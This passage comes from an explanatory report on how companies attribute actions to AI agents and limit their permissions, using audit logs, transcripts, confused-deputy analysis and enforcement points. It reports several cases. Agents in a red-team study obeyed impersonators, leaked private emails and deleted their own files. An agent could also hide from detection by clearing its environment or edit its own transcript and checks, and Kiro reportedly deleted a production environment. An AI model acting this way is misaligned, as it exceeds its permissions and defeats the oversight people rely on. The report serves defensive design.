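Fifteen is a minimum because it includes each agent only once, however many copies were running, and leaves out anyone who had stolen the account's key, who could also have deleted the table.

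Alice's account leaves fewer candidates than the shared account. If she lends it to a single agent, the only candidates are Alice and that agent. But the log doesn't show which of them deleted the table, and the company may care more about whether it was a person or a program than about which program it was.

The session identifier lets the investigator narrow forty copies down to one, and it doesn't require a separate account. All twelve agents could keep using "data-tools" and send a session identifier with each command. But any program with the shared key could send another agent's identifier, or none. If an authorization server puts the identifier in a signed token, the agent can't change it. South's claim that delegation lets a log record "which specific agent instance" acted is true only with signed tokens like this.

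Some existing logs nearly match the last row. GitHub's *Audit log events for agents* describes entries with a field that marks the actor as an AI agent, another that identifies the person who started the work, and a session identifier if the event came from an agent session. Administrators can search the last 180 days of entries.

### Finding the agent in other records

Suppose the company has only the "data-tools" entry. The database may also have recorded the network address the command came from. If "table-cleaner" and three other agents run on one server that no engineer was using, the address cuts the fifteen candidates to four. The address doesn't help if all the company's programs reach the database through one gateway, because every command then arrives from the same address.

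Agents' transcripts can narrow the list much further. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) studied the traces left by OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people run on their own machines. They had the agent perform a series of actions, copied the disk after each one, and compared the copies to see which files had changed. The most useful files were the session transcripts, which record each tool request with its arguments and an identifier, and the matching result with a timestamp and a field that marks errors.

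If the company's agents keep records like these, someone can search all twelve sets for a "DROP TABLE orders" request that succeeded at 03:12:07. A match would identify the agent and the session, even though fifteen users share the account. If two agents sent the command in the same second, the slower one would normally have received an error, because a table can be deleted only once.

The transcript may also show who gave the instruction. OpenClaw's copies of messages from Telegram, for example, include the sender's name and user ID. But when OpenClaw's main agent starts a helper agent, the instructions it gives the helper appear in the helper's transcript as messages from the user, so an investigator could mistake them for a person's request.

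The OpenID group's claim is therefore too strong for a company with complete transcripts. Many companies won't have them, and even complete transcripts may not show which agent deleted the table. If "table-cleaner" deleted it by running a script called "tidy.py", a search of the transcripts for the delete command could find nothing. The investigator would need a copy of the script as it was on Saturday.

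The three engineers also complicate attribution because they don't leave transcripts. If no agent's transcript contains the command, the investigator may suspect an engineer. That inference works only if the records for all twelve agents are complete, because an agent with a missing file could also have issued the command.

Records can disappear before anyone looks for them. OpenClaw deletes runtime logs that are more than 24 hours old, usually the next time it starts. It can also drop a helper agent from its list an hour after the helper starts. Transcripts last longer, and when a session is deleted, OpenClaw only renames the transcript file. On Monday, an investigator might have Saturday's transcript but not the runtime log needed to check it.

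That check matters because an agent that can write to its own disk may be able to alter its transcript. Gruber and Hilgert suggest looking for tool requests that appear in the runtime log but not in the transcript. The database's own log is harder for the agent to alter, unless the agent also administers the database. This is one of the better arguments for putting the agent's name in the database log.

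Collecting transcripts centrally while agents work would reduce the risk of loss and tampering. *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview* (GitHub, 2026) describes a feature that sends prompts, responses and tool calls to a company's own monitoring system, including those from sessions in several code editors. According to GitHub, each record contains a user ID and a timestamp in milliseconds. GitHub trims records larger than 1 MB, so a very long one could lose the command an investigator needs.

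An outside supplier may hold the records for some of the twelve agents. Alice's company might then have only the commands that reached its database. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses an imagined incident to show that investigators can reach different conclusions depending on whether they can examine the AI system's internals, only its logs, or only its inputs and outputs.

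A separate account would rule out the three engineers and eleven agents at once, even if none of them had kept any records. The company would still need transcripts to find the right copy among forty.

### When a person and an agent do the same work

The time of a command can be a useful clue to whether a person or an agent issued it, since few people delete tables at 3 a.m. on a Saturday. It helps much less when a person and an agent do similar work during the same hours.

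The private equity and insurance cases that the OpenID group's members reported are both of this kind. If a merger document leaked from a firm whose AI assistant logs in as a partner, the log might show that the partner had opened it, but this would prove little because the partner opens such documents anyway. When an agent decides insurance claims using a human adjuster's login, a customer who appeals may want to know whether a person considered the claim, but the log shows the adjuster's name either way.

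The group says this defeats both internal controls and the audits that regulators require. These are members' reports rather than measurements, and they include no example of a failed investigation.

Transcripts could prove that an agent submitted a particular claim decision. It is harder to prove that the adjuster made another decision personally, because a missing transcript could also mean that somebody lost or deleted it. A company that wants to show regulators which decisions people made needs to reliably record who made each decision at the time.

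*'누구 대신 일했나' 남긴다⋯AWS, 기업용 AI 에이전트에 업무 과정 기록 기능 도입* (최, 2026), a Korean news report, describes Amazon's WorkSpaces for AI agents, which gives an agent a virtual desktop where it can click and type in ordinary business software. Amazon lists insurance claims among its uses. A feature announced in November lets the agent work with a particular employee's permissions. The system still authenticates the employee and the agent separately and records both identities. The service can also capture the screen just before each action and assemble the images into a video. An investigator could then check which documents were open when the agent rejected a claim.

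Investigators have to allow for the possibility that a company uses several arrangements at once. In Anthropic's Claude Tag, for example, work that Claude does through a personal connector appears under the connector owner's name, so searching a calendar's log for Claude's account would miss it.

### Recognising an agent on an engineer's laptop

An agent that borrows an engineer's access can still leave its own name in the log. Steele (2026), in *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation*, built a demonstration for coding agents that run on Mac laptops and use Amazon's cloud, AWS. It works roughly as follows:

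1. The agent starts a command-line tool that needs access to AWS. The tool asks Steele's program for credentials.
2. Steele's program checks its environment variables, which are settings that one program passes to another when it starts it. Many coding agents include a session identifier. Claude Code sets one called `CLAUDE_CODE_SESSION_ID`, and OpenAI's Codex sets `CODEX_THREAD_ID`.
3. The program reports what it found to the demonstration's own identity provider. A feature of macOS 27 called App Attest lets the provider verify that the report came from an unaltered copy of the program. Without this check, an agent could send a false report of its own.
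4. The identity provider issues a signed token that identifies the engineer and, if the program detected an agent, the agent and its session.
5. AWS accepts the token and copies these details into CloudTrail, its audit log. It does this through trusted identity propagation, a feature that AWS had recently extended.

Steele's sample entry comes from a session with a coding agent called Amp. Among the usual account identifiers and times, it contains these details:

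| Field | Value | What it tells an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| `subject` | aidan | Whose access the agent used |
| `agent` | amp | Which agent made the request |
| `agent_session` | An identifier that begins "T-01a23088" | Which conversation to look up in Amp |
| `device_serial` | The laptop's serial number | Which machine the request came from |
| `agent_evidence` | env | That the program recognised the agent from its environment variables |

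This one entry records the account, the agent, the session and the engineer. Amp didn't need a permanent account or a key of its own, so the demonstration shows that attribution is possible without either. The company does have to issue a token for the agent's session that differs from the one the engineer would get.

The method relies on agents not concealing themselves. Steele thinks this is usually reasonable, because agents identify themselves to the tools they start. But he calls the detection "best-effort" and says that a malicious agent could start a tool with an empty environment and disguise which program had launched it. App Attest would still confirm that Steele's program was genuine, but the program would find no sign of an agent, so the log would contain only Aidan's name, as if he had typed the command himself.

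An entry without an agent's name is therefore weak evidence that a person acted. An entry that names an agent can also be wrong, because an engineer could set `AMP_THREAD_ID`, the variable that Amp uses, before typing a destructive command, and then blame the agent. Looking up the conversation in Amp would probably expose this, since the conversation wouldn't contain the command.

Steele's program also encrypts the credentials it saves on the laptop, using a key held in the Mac's security hardware, and ties them to the result of the agent check. An agent therefore can't simply read credentials left over from the engineer's own work, but it could still bypass the program if it found an ordinary AWS key elsewhere on the laptop.

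Steele presents this as a way to improve operations, and he warns that an AI wrote the code and that he hasn't reviewed it closely. His sample entry records a request that only looks up which AWS identity is in use. A deletion elsewhere in AWS might leave a less complete record. In its documentation on adding users' identities to temporary roles, AWS warns that not all its services log the field that identifies the user.

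AWS's "source identity" feature, which records who is behind a shared role, also takes preparation. AWS's *Monitor and control actions taken with assumed roles* advises administrators to configure test roles, check the resulting logs and train users before they require a source identity.

### Telling agents' code from people's

If the log has no reliable name for the agent, an investigator might try to identify it from its work. Researchers have tested this on GitHub, where millions of code changes are public and some are known to come from agents. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a pull request is a proposal to add one or more commits to a project.

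According to *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), the coding agents Copilot, Devin and Google Jules open GitHub pull requests from their own bot accounts, while Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and, in most cases, Cursor use the developer's account. Copilot's cloud agent is especially easy to trace. Each of its commits lists Copilot as the author and the person who assigned the task as co-author, and links to the session log, according to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026).

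Claude Code normally adds a line to the commit message naming Claude as a co-author. Researchers depend on such marks. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026), for example, treats any commit without a recognised mark as the developer's own. But users can change or remove Claude Code's line and turn off Cursor's mark.

For *Agent or Human?*, Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 projects, removed the signs that identified five coding agents, and tested whether software could still pick out the agents' commits. Given one commit from an agent and one from a person, their best detector on the full test set gave the agent's commit the higher score about 86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

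Because agents wrote only 5.9% of the commits in the test, about a third of the commits the detector flags would be theirs. In a typical batch of 1,000, agents would have written 59. The detector would flag about 88 commits, roughly 29 by agents and 59 by people, and miss the other 30 agent commits. Some of the apparent mistakes may be undeclared agent commits, because the researchers counted a commit as human if it had no recognised mark and didn't come from a known bot.

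Most of the signal came from message length and the amount of code changed. In a typical project, the median Claude Code message had 73 words, compared with 10 for the median human message. When Horikawa and colleagues compared commits of similar size from the same project and month, one detector's score for Claude Code fell from 79% to 54%, little better than guessing. A vocabulary-based detector trained only on other agents' work did no better on Claude Code's commits.

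Ghaleb is more optimistic in *AgenTag* (2026). His system distinguished agents' pull requests from people's with a balanced F1 score of 0.89, where 1 would mean that it found every agent's pull request without any false alarms. He classified whole pull requests, which contain more text than single commits, and used a balanced sample. In a project where people do most of the work, a system with the same error rates would mistake many more people's pull requests for agents'. Nearly all the information useful to his system came from the descriptions and commit messages rather than the code.

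A detector would have even less evidence in the case of the deleted table, because the command "DROP TABLE orders" is three words long, has no message attached, and is exactly what an engineer would type.

Even an agent label doesn't prove that an agent wrote the code. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (November 2026) reports an audit of 325 accepted pull requests with agent labels. Agents had made the substantive changes in 67.1% of them and people in 6.2%, while both had contributed in 21.8%. The rest were unclear.

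Horikawa and colleagues describe a dispute that these methods couldn't settle. The maintainer of an open-source media player rejected a pull request that changed 95 files, saying that AI had probably generated it. The contributor said that AI tools had only helped with autocompletion. None of the commits had an agent's mark, and the available evidence didn't establish who was right. Horikawa and colleagues conclude that detectors can help people choose which commits to review but can't replace a record made at the time. They recommend signed information that survives later edits.

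These studies test whether researchers can recognise agents' work. No published experiment seems to compare investigations with and without separate identities. Such an experiment could give several teams the same incident, vary only the accounts in the logs, and measure how often and how quickly each team found the right session. Gruber and Hilgert came closest to testing an investigation, but they examined one installation of one agent, knew what it had done, and didn't vary the account it used. The surveys of traceability recorded only whether companies thought they could trace their agents.

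The case for separate accounts therefore rests mainly on reasoning about what each log contains. That reasoning is fairly secure for the deleted table, since an account name with one user rules out more candidates than a name shared by fifteen. It is unknown how much time separate accounts would save a real company, or how many investigations would fail without them.

### Why the agent acted and who is to blame

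Even the best entry in the table, which records that session 7f3a of "table-cleaner" deleted the orders while working for Alice, doesn't show whether she asked for this. She might have told the agent to delete "orders", or to remove unused tables. The agent might have read an old document that described "orders" as obsolete, or an attacker might have planted that document.

Gruber and Hilgert suggest classifying an action as directly instructed, as an interpretation of an ambiguous instruction, as the agent's own initiative, or as indeterminate. To choose between these, the company needs the messages and documents the agent received. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) proposes a system that would record agents' work and link each action to the retrieved text that influenced it. In one of its scenarios, a coding agent deletes a production database, and investigators have to establish which tool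 request ran, which safeguard checked it and whether a person approved it.

Even a very full record may leave the agent's reasons uncertain. The transcript may contain some of the model's reasoning, but Gruber and Hilgert found that this depends on what the provider returns, which is often a summary. OpenClaw doesn't permanently store the complete text that the model received before each decision, and its memory files may have changed since the incident.

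Knowing the reason doesn't settle who is to blame, either. If Alice's request was vague, she might share responsibility with the administrator who let the agent delete tables and the developer who didn't require confirmation. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), which proposes a way of reporting agent incidents, recommends stating whether the agent used a particular person's permissions or had a separate identity. This would help readers see who had given the agent its access. But the paper also points out that even when every identity check works, an agent can faithfully carry out a dangerous instruction from a properly authenticated user.

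The OpenID group wants logs to record who issued each token, which agent received it, who was behind the request, what permissions were granted, when they applied, and whether access was finally allowed or refused. An investigator could use these records to establish that "table-cleaner" had permission to delete the table on Alice's behalf. Deciding whether anyone should have given it that permission requires judging the company's choices.

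Contracts and workplace rules can assign responsibility without answering these questions. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) cites research which found that coding agents' terms of service consistently make the human user legally responsible for the code. If Alice's employer adopted a similar rule for its databases, she would be responsible for the missing table even if the transcript showed that she had only asked for a list of old tables.

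## Whose permissions should limit the agent?

In the example of the missing orders table, "table-cleaner" could delete the table because its account had permission to delete tables. If the database checks only the agent's account, the agent can delete the table even if Alice couldn't. This problem is much older than AI agents. Organisations that agree on giving agents separate accounts disagree about whether an agent should be able to do more for a person than that person could do alone. Okta, which sells login systems, thinks it never should, but Anthropic lets Claude Tag do this in shared channels.

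### The compiler that overwrote the billing records

In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells what he calls a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that turns code into something a computer can execute, and name a file where it would write debugging notes.

The compiler kept statistics on how people used the programming language, in a file in a system directory called SYSX. So that the compiler could save these statistics, Tymshare gave it permission to write to any file in that directory, which also contained the company's billing records. One customer learned the name of the billing file and told the compiler to write its debugging notes there. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write to that file, and the notes replaced the billing records.

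Norm Hardy considers having the compiler refuse to put debugging notes in SYSX, but some people might have a good reason to want them there. It could refuse only that one file name, but the directory contained other sensitive files, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. He concludes that the problem arose because the compiler had permissions from two sources, its customer and Tymshare, and no way to state which it was using. It needed Tymshare's permission to save the statistics, but should have used only the customer's to save the notes.

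Tymshare added a command that let a program choose between the two sets of permissions. This would have protected the billing file, but some programs needed more than two sets. Hardy preferred capabilities, each of which is a reference to a particular thing that also gives permission to use it. The customer would hand the compiler a capability for an output file, and the compiler would have another for the statistics file. A customer without access to the billing file would have no capability to hand over for it, so knowing its name would be useless. By 1988 Hardy worked for Key Logic, which had built an operating system based on capabilities.

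An AI agent with its own account can have the same problem as Hardy's compiler. Suppose "backup-checker" can write anywhere in the company's storage, and someone asks it to save its summary under the payroll file's name. The storage service checks the agent's account and lets it overwrite the payroll file. The company could apply Hardy's idea by having people attach a file instead of naming one, so that the agent can use only that file. This works less well when the agent's job is to find the right file.

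### Two requests under three rules

Let U be the set of operations that the user may perform, A the set that the agent's own account may perform, and T the set that the task needs. An agent that borrows the user's account can perform everything in U, and an agent that uses its own account can perform everything in A. Strict delegation allows only the operations that are in all three sets, U ∩ A ∩ T.

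Alice has wide access to the company's systems, while Ben, a contractor, has very little. Each asks "backup-checker" why last night's backup failed.

| Operation | May Alice do it? | May Ben do it? | May the agent do it? | Does the task need it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the backup logs (L) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Read the job history (H) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Delete old backups (D) | Yes | No | Yes | No |
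| Change the production database (P) | Yes | No | No | No |

So A = {L, H, D} and T = {L, H}. For Alice, U = {L, H, D, P}, and for Ben, U = {H}. The three rules then allow the following:

| Rule | Alice's request | Ben's request |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowed account: U | L, H, D, P | H |
| Agent's own account: A | L, H, D | L, H, D |
| Strict delegation: U ∩ A ∩ T | L, H | H |

With Alice's account, the agent could respond to a failed backup by changing the production database. With its own account, it couldn't do that but could still delete old backups. Under strict delegation, it would have read-only access.

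If the agent uses its own account for Ben's request, it can read logs that Ben isn't allowed to open and tell him what they contain. He could also have it delete old backups. If it borrows his account or uses strict delegation, it can read only the job history and may not be able to explain the failure. That restriction is right if the logs contain customers' details, but just a nuisance if someone forgot to give Ben access.

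A borrowed account therefore gives the agent more access than its own account when Alice asks, and less when Ben does. A company whose agent works mainly for senior engineers benefits most from limiting the agent to A, while one whose agent takes requests from everybody has more reason to worry about ignoring U.

U and T also protect against different mistakes. If Ben asks the agent to delete old backups, T includes deletion because that is the task, so only the limit on Ben's access prevents it. If Alice asks a question and the agent starts deleting backups, only T prevents it, because Alice is allowed to delete them.

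T is the hardest of the three to establish. The company can look up U and A in its existing lists of permissions, but T has to be inferred from a request in ordinary language. A simpler rule is to leave T out and allow U ∩ A. Ben would still be limited to the job history, but the agent could delete old backups while answering Alice's question.

### Okta's salary test

Okta's *An AI agent is not a service app* (2026) reports a test of this simpler rule. Okta connected an assistant to a server with three permissions: to read one's own pay, to read everyone's pay, and to change anyone's pay. An engineer had only the first permission, a compensation planner had the first two, and the chief financial officer had all three. The assistant requested progressively more access for each of them.

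When Okta set up the assistant as an ordinary service app, the authorization server granted every request, and an engineer's assistant received permission to read and change every salary in the company. The token identified the engineer as the user, but the server had not checked what the engineer was allowed to do. Okta then gave the assistant its own identity and used the identity assertion grant that Parecki and colleagues are developing. With this setup, the server refused all three requests that exceeded the user's own permissions.

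Okta attributes the difference to the separate identity. But the two versions also used different procedures to issue tokens, and the server applied the user's limits in only one of them. A server that applied the same limits to a service app could presumably have refused those requests too. The test therefore supports checking the user's limits more than it supports using any particular type of account.

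The chief financial officer's assistant received all the access it requested in both versions. Okta considers this correct because he is entitled to it. But without a limit based on the task, a prompt injection could lead his assistant to change salaries when he had only asked to see his own.

### Jobs that need more access than the user has

Strict delegation would have stopped Hardy's compiler from saving its statistics, because that required Tymshare's permission rather than the user's. It would also stop an agent from issuing refunds to customers, because customers have no permissions in the payment system and U ∩ A is therefore empty.

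The company wouldn't want customers to have access to the payment system, so it could give the agent a narrow permission of its own, such as refunding an order up to its original price and only to the card that paid for it. Customers could then trigger refunds they can't make themselves, but only within limits the company had set in advance.

A company may therefore need different rules for different operations. It might apply an employee's permissions when an agent reads documents for that employee, and the agent's own permissions when it issues refunds. The agent then has two sources of permission, like the compiler, and its software has to use the right one for each operation.

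Claude Tag now combines two sources of permissions when it uses a requester's personal connectors alongside the channel's service accounts. According to Anthropic, Claude is supposed to treat other people's messages in the thread as information about the requester's task, not as instructions. This depends partly on the model interpreting the conversation correctly.

### A repository in a shared channel

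For most work in channels, Claude Tag limits the agent to the permissions of its own account. If a channel's settings give Claude access to a code repository, a member who can't open the repository can ask Claude to read it. Anthropic calls this "unusual" but considers it necessary for agents that work with several people at once and keep working when those people are away.

Giving Claude its own credentials also has practical advantages. An administrator connects a tool once, and everyone in the channel can use it, so the same request works whichever colleague makes it. To end Claude's access, the company can revoke one identity instead of checking dozens of employees' accounts.

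Anthropic doesn't use this rule in all its products. Its ordinary connectors use each person's permissions, so Claude can't open a file for someone who couldn't open it directly. However, Anthropic notes that custom connectors with a shared credential can reach whatever that credential can. Slack's own GitHub integration also uses each person's GitHub access, according to Tenable's *Understanding Claude Tag’s access model in Slack* (2026).

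Tenable, a security company, points out that Claude Tag doesn't link the Slack user who makes a request to that user's permissions in the connected service. Inviting someone to a channel can therefore let them use Claude's access to code or customer records, even though the person inviting them may only have meant to include them in a conversation. In most workspaces, anyone can join a public channel. According to Anthropic, if an administrator turns Claude on in a channel shared with another company, that company's staff can also use the channel's connections.

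Tenable also describes a benefit of the design, which is that Claude can change things only in places an administrator has chosen, whereas using the user's account could let it make changes anywhere the user can. Tenable raised the access model with Anthropic on 30 June 2026. Anthropic explained how it works within three hours, and later passed Tenable's comments on the setup process to its product team.

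Krishanu Borah, who works for the agent security company Akto, is more critical. In *7 Claude Tag Security Risks* (2026), he calls the practice "authorization laundering" and gives the example of a product manager who has Claude reverse a software release that the manager couldn't reverse alone. Neither Borah nor Tenable reports a case of anyone exploiting this.

Borah also raises the problem of who can read the answer. Suppose Alice asks Claude about the backup logs in a channel that includes Ben. Alice is allowed to read the logs, but Claude's reply also shows their contents to Ben, whether or not he has access. Neither checking Alice's permissions nor using her personal connector prevents this. According to the blog page *Claude Tag*, Claude Tag's automatic check for sensitive results doesn't consider whether the other channel members have the same access.

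Anthropic tells administrators that they can match a channel's access to its least-privileged member. This means A should contain only operations that every member may perform, so in a channel of three people it should lie within U₁ ∩ U₂ ∩ U₃. Nobody then gains access by asking Claude, and everyone who reads an answer could have looked it up. But if Ben joins a channel of ten engineers, Claude has to stop reading the backup logs for all of them. Administrators would also need to recheck the settings whenever a member joined or lost access to something.

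Tenable's recommendations are less strict. It advises companies to give each channel only the connections and repositories it needs, and to keep sensitive access in private channels where only certain administrators can add members. It also recommends using each person's own permissions where the work allows. On the Enterprise plan, a company can choose which employees may direct Claude. This would keep Ben from using it but wouldn't hide Claude's replies from him.

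### The planned check on the requester

In June 2026, Anthropic announced plans for an "identity-aware overlay", under which Claude would act only if both the channel's settings and the requester's permissions allowed it (the U ∩ A rule). Claude could then read the backup logs when one of the ten engineers asked, but not when Ben did. Tenable says the check will be optional, and that companies will also be able to rely on the user's permissions alone in a particular channel.

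The check had not shipped by August, according to Borah, and doesn't appear to have shipped by early December. Anthropic still states in its documentation that what Claude can do "never changes based on who asked" and doesn't mention the new check there. The personal connectors released in September are a different feature that adds the requester's access for a particular task but doesn't reduce the channel's access for people who have less.

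Anthropic would also have to decide whose permissions to check for scheduled tasks, which have no requester when they run. It plans to let a user approve a single sensitive action without permanently expanding Claude's access. That could help with actions that people in a channel need only once a month, since Claude wouldn't have to keep the permission in between.

### Requests the agent should have refused

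Guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describes a hypothetical purchasing agent. The agencies call the agent a confused deputy because an attacker uses carefully worded requests to make it do things that an ordinary user couldn't. In the scenario, the organisation had reviewed the agent's permissions only when first deploying it, and other agents had come to trust it.

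In a second scenario from the guidance, an agent installs security updates and can write to files across the company's devices. A malicious employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to install an update and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both. Checking the employee's permissions would prevent this, but a limit based on the task might not, because the employee explicitly made deleting the logs part of the task.

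That check might not protect the purchasing agent, because its attacker controls a tool and may not appear as a user. If the agent works for a manager who can approve payments, both the manager's permissions and the agent's could allow a fraudulent payment. The company would need to restrict the agent to particular suppliers and amounts.

There is also experimental evidence of agents obeying people they shouldn't. In February 2026, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues had twenty AI researchers interact with six agents over two weeks and encouraged the researchers to try to break them. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes eleven case studies. The agents used OpenClaw, and each ran on its own virtual machine. People gave them instructions by email and through the chat service Discord. Each agent had an owner, and the study calls everyone else a non-owner.

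The agents carried out most requests from non-owners, including requests to run commands and transfer files, unless the request looked openly harmful. One researcher told an agent that he urgently needed to find a lost email and asked for a list of recent messages. The agent gave him 124 records, mostly of emails that had nothing to do with him, and then the text of nine unrelated emails. Another agent refused to give a researcher the Social Security number in its owner's email. When the researcher asked for the whole email instead, the agent sent it with the number included.

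Separate machines and accounts didn't prevent any of this, because they identified the agents but not the people giving them instructions. Under strict delegation, a non-owner would have no permission to read the mailbox, so U ∩ A ∩ T wouldn't include that permission either, however persuasive the request.

Limiting an agent to a person's permissions requires knowing who that person is. In another case, a researcher changed his Discord display name to match that of an agent's owner. In their existing channel, the agent noticed that his permanent user ID didn't match the owner's and refused. He then opened a new private channel, where the agent couldn't see the earlier conversation, and it accepted him as its owner. It followed his instructions to delete its memory and configuration files and give him administrative access.

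Shapira and colleagues suggest including the owner's permanent ID in the agent's instructions, though they note that this works only on Discord. It would be safer for the software that receives the messages to compare the sender's ID with the owner's before passing anything to the model, so that the check doesn't depend on the model detecting a mismatch.

The study shows that these failures can happen but doesn't estimate how often they do. The agents had unusually few restrictions. The researchers also left out OpenClaw's recommended security measures, such as blocking direct messages to an agent from untrusted people. Even so, the agents resisted some of the attacks.

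### An engineer's permissions at Amazon

In December 2025, an agent reportedly caused an outage at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, while using an engineer's broad permissions. The Financial Times reported that engineers had allowed Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, to make changes, and that Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". This interrupted a customer-facing system for 13 hours, according to The Standard's account of the report. Amazon's AI tools had the same permissions as the people operating them. The engineers also hadn't needed a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require, according to a summary of the report by the news site The Decoder.

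Amazon disputes this account. It attributes the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and says the same could have happened with any developer tool or with a manual change. According to Amazon, the interruption was brief and affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions. The Financial Times also reported a second incident involving an AI tool, but Amazon calls the newspaper's claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false".

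A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer had used "a role with broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorization before acting unless users change its settings. Amazon didn't say in its statement whether Kiro deleted anything or whether the engineer approved it.

Amazon and its critics at least agree that the permissions were too broad. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that "AI or not", such a tool probably shouldn't have that much access without peer review. In the earlier example's terms, U was larger than Amazon had intended, and neither A nor T reduced it.

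A separate account for Kiro would have helped only if Amazon had given it less access than the engineer had. If Kiro's account had the same misconfigured role, Kiro could have made the same change under its own name. Checking the engineer's permissions as well wouldn't have prevented the change, because the engineer's role allowed it. Even a limit based on the task might have failed, since an agent with a legitimate reason to change an environment may also need permission to delete parts of it.

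After the incident, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production systems. A second engineer who saw a deletion before it happened could catch it whether Kiro was using its own account or someone else's.

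## Which safeguards need a separate identity to work?

Safeguards need separate identities when they have to treat one caller differently from another. If engineers and agents both reach a database as "data-tools", for example, a company can't let engineers delete tables while stopping agents from doing so. The OpenID Foundation group argues that many security controls assume each credential belongs to one actor who behaves consistently, and that agents with borrowed credentials break this assumption. Peer review, which Amazon made mandatory after the Kiro outage, works whichever account made a change.

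The following safeguards need different information about the caller. A separate account is one way to provide it, but sometimes there are others.

| Safeguard | What it does | What it has to know about the caller |
|---|---|---|
| Access rules for agents only | Refuses agents some things that people may do | Whether the caller is an agent, and sometimes which agent |
| Rate and spending limits | Cap requests or money over a period | Which requests to add together |
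| Detection of unusual behaviour | Raises an alarm when behaviour changes | Whose past behaviour to use for comparison |
| Separate author and approver | Stops people from approving their own changes | Who wrote the change and who is approving it |
| Human approval | Holds a risky action until a person agrees | Whether the approval came from a person |
| Revocation | Ends a caller's access | Which credentials the caller can use |

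### One request through an enforcement point

A company can apply several of these safeguards at an enforcement point, a program outside the agent that decides whether each request may go ahead. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* describes one. Suppose Alice's company had used a similar design for its database and had given "table-cleaner" its own account. The attempt to delete the "orders" table might have gone like this:

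1. The model outputs a request to delete "orders". The program around it sends the request to the enforcement point, using a certificate that expires within minutes.
2. The enforcement point checks the certificate and makes the program prove that it holds the matching private key. It takes the agent's name from the certificate, because the program could write any name in the request itself.
3. It checks whether an administrator has switched off "table-cleaner".
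4. It looks up the rule for this agent and this type of action. The rule lets "table-cleaner" delete tables whose names begin with "temp_".
5. It compares the details of the request with the rule. The name "orders" doesn't begin with "temp_", so it decides to refuse.
6. It logs the agent, the action and the decision. Each log entry contains a fingerprint of the one before, which makes later tampering easier to detect.
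7. It sends the refusal to the agent's program.

If the company had no rule about deleting tables, the enforcement point would also refuse. It would record the type of action, so an administrator could see what agents were attempting and decide whether to write a rule.

With the "data-tools" account, step 2 would identify the caller to the enforcement point only as one of fifteen users. An administrator could still have saved the "orders" table by forbidding that account to delete it. But if the three engineers sometimes need to delete ordinary tables, a rule that lets them would also let all twelve agents delete those tables.

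The enforcement point has to check every request, because an earlier decision may no longer be safe. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical support agent that relies on permission decisions saved when it started. An attacker takes over a scheduling tool connected to the agent and can then use account-management functions that should have required a fresh check.

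In the *Five Primitives* design, the agent's program receives the decision and then proceeds or stops, so a faulty program with another route to the database could ignore a refusal. A safer design has the enforcement point hold the only credential and forward approved requests itself, as Agent Proxy does for many of Claude Tag's connections.

### Checks inside the agent's own program

A developer could instead write the "temp_" rule into the program that runs "table-cleaner". According to *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, this is the most common approach and structurally the weakest. An attacker who takes over the program can remove the check, and an agent that can edit its own files might be able to do so too. The same team maintains both the agent and the check, so someone under pressure to get the agent working can drop the rule in the same update. If a customer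 disputes what happened, the company's evidence comes from the same program whose behavior is in question.

An outside enforcement point has drawbacks, though. Every action has to wait for a decision, and to remain safe, the enforcement point must refuse all requests if it fails, which stops every agent. The paper's design also needs a helper program beside each agent to obtain its credentials, which has been the largest obstacle to adoption. The system runs in a few private pilots, and the paper gives no measurements of whether it prevents incidents. For fifty days during development, a component meant to verify records reported that it was ready but checked nothing.

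The paper accepts that checks inside the agent's program are simpler and sufficient for agents that have a small, fixed set of actions, work within one organisation, and never need to prove to an outsider what they did.

### Access rules for agents only

In Microsoft's Entra system, an administrator can block all agents from a resource except those on an approved list. Microsoft requires a company to register at least one agent identity before setting up such a rule. If an agent logs in with a human user's account, Entra treats it as that user and the rule doesn't apply.

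According to Microsoft, Entra allows every token request from an agent identity unless a company adds a rule that blocks unapproved agents. A company could therefore give each of its agents an identity and still place no extra limits on them.

Rules that apply only to agents don't always require separate accounts, as Amazon Web Services (AWS) shows. AWS runs servers that connect agents to its services through the Model Context Protocol. According to AWS, its main server uses the developer's own credentials but marks each request that passes through it. AWS gives an example of a rule that blocks the deletion of stored files when this mark is present. Under that rule, a developer could still delete a file from her terminal, but her agent couldn't delete it through the server, even though both use her account.

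The agent can't forge the mark, because AWS adds it. But an agent that can run ordinary commands may be able to call the storage service directly, and those requests have no mark. AWS acknowledges this gap and recommends sending agents through its own servers where possible. If a company runs its own server instead, that server has to add a label, and the company must trust that nobody has altered the server's code.

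The mark identifies the server and not the agent, so it can support a rule that no agent may delete files, but not a rule that only "backup-checker" may delete them. The second rule needs a separate identity, or at least a trustworthy label, for each agent.

### Limits and alarms

Suppose the database allows each account 1,000 queries an hour, and the users of "data-tools" normally make 600 between them. If "table-cleaner" gets stuck in a loop and makes another 400 in a few minutes, the database refuses queries from all fifteen users for the rest of the hour. The company could raise the limit to 12,000, allowing 1,000 for each agent, but then one faulty agent could use the entire allowance.

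If the agent used Alice's account, its loop would lock her out of the database. The OpenID Foundation group warns that an attacker can cause such a loop deliberately, to run up costs or deny service to the person whose identity the agent is using.

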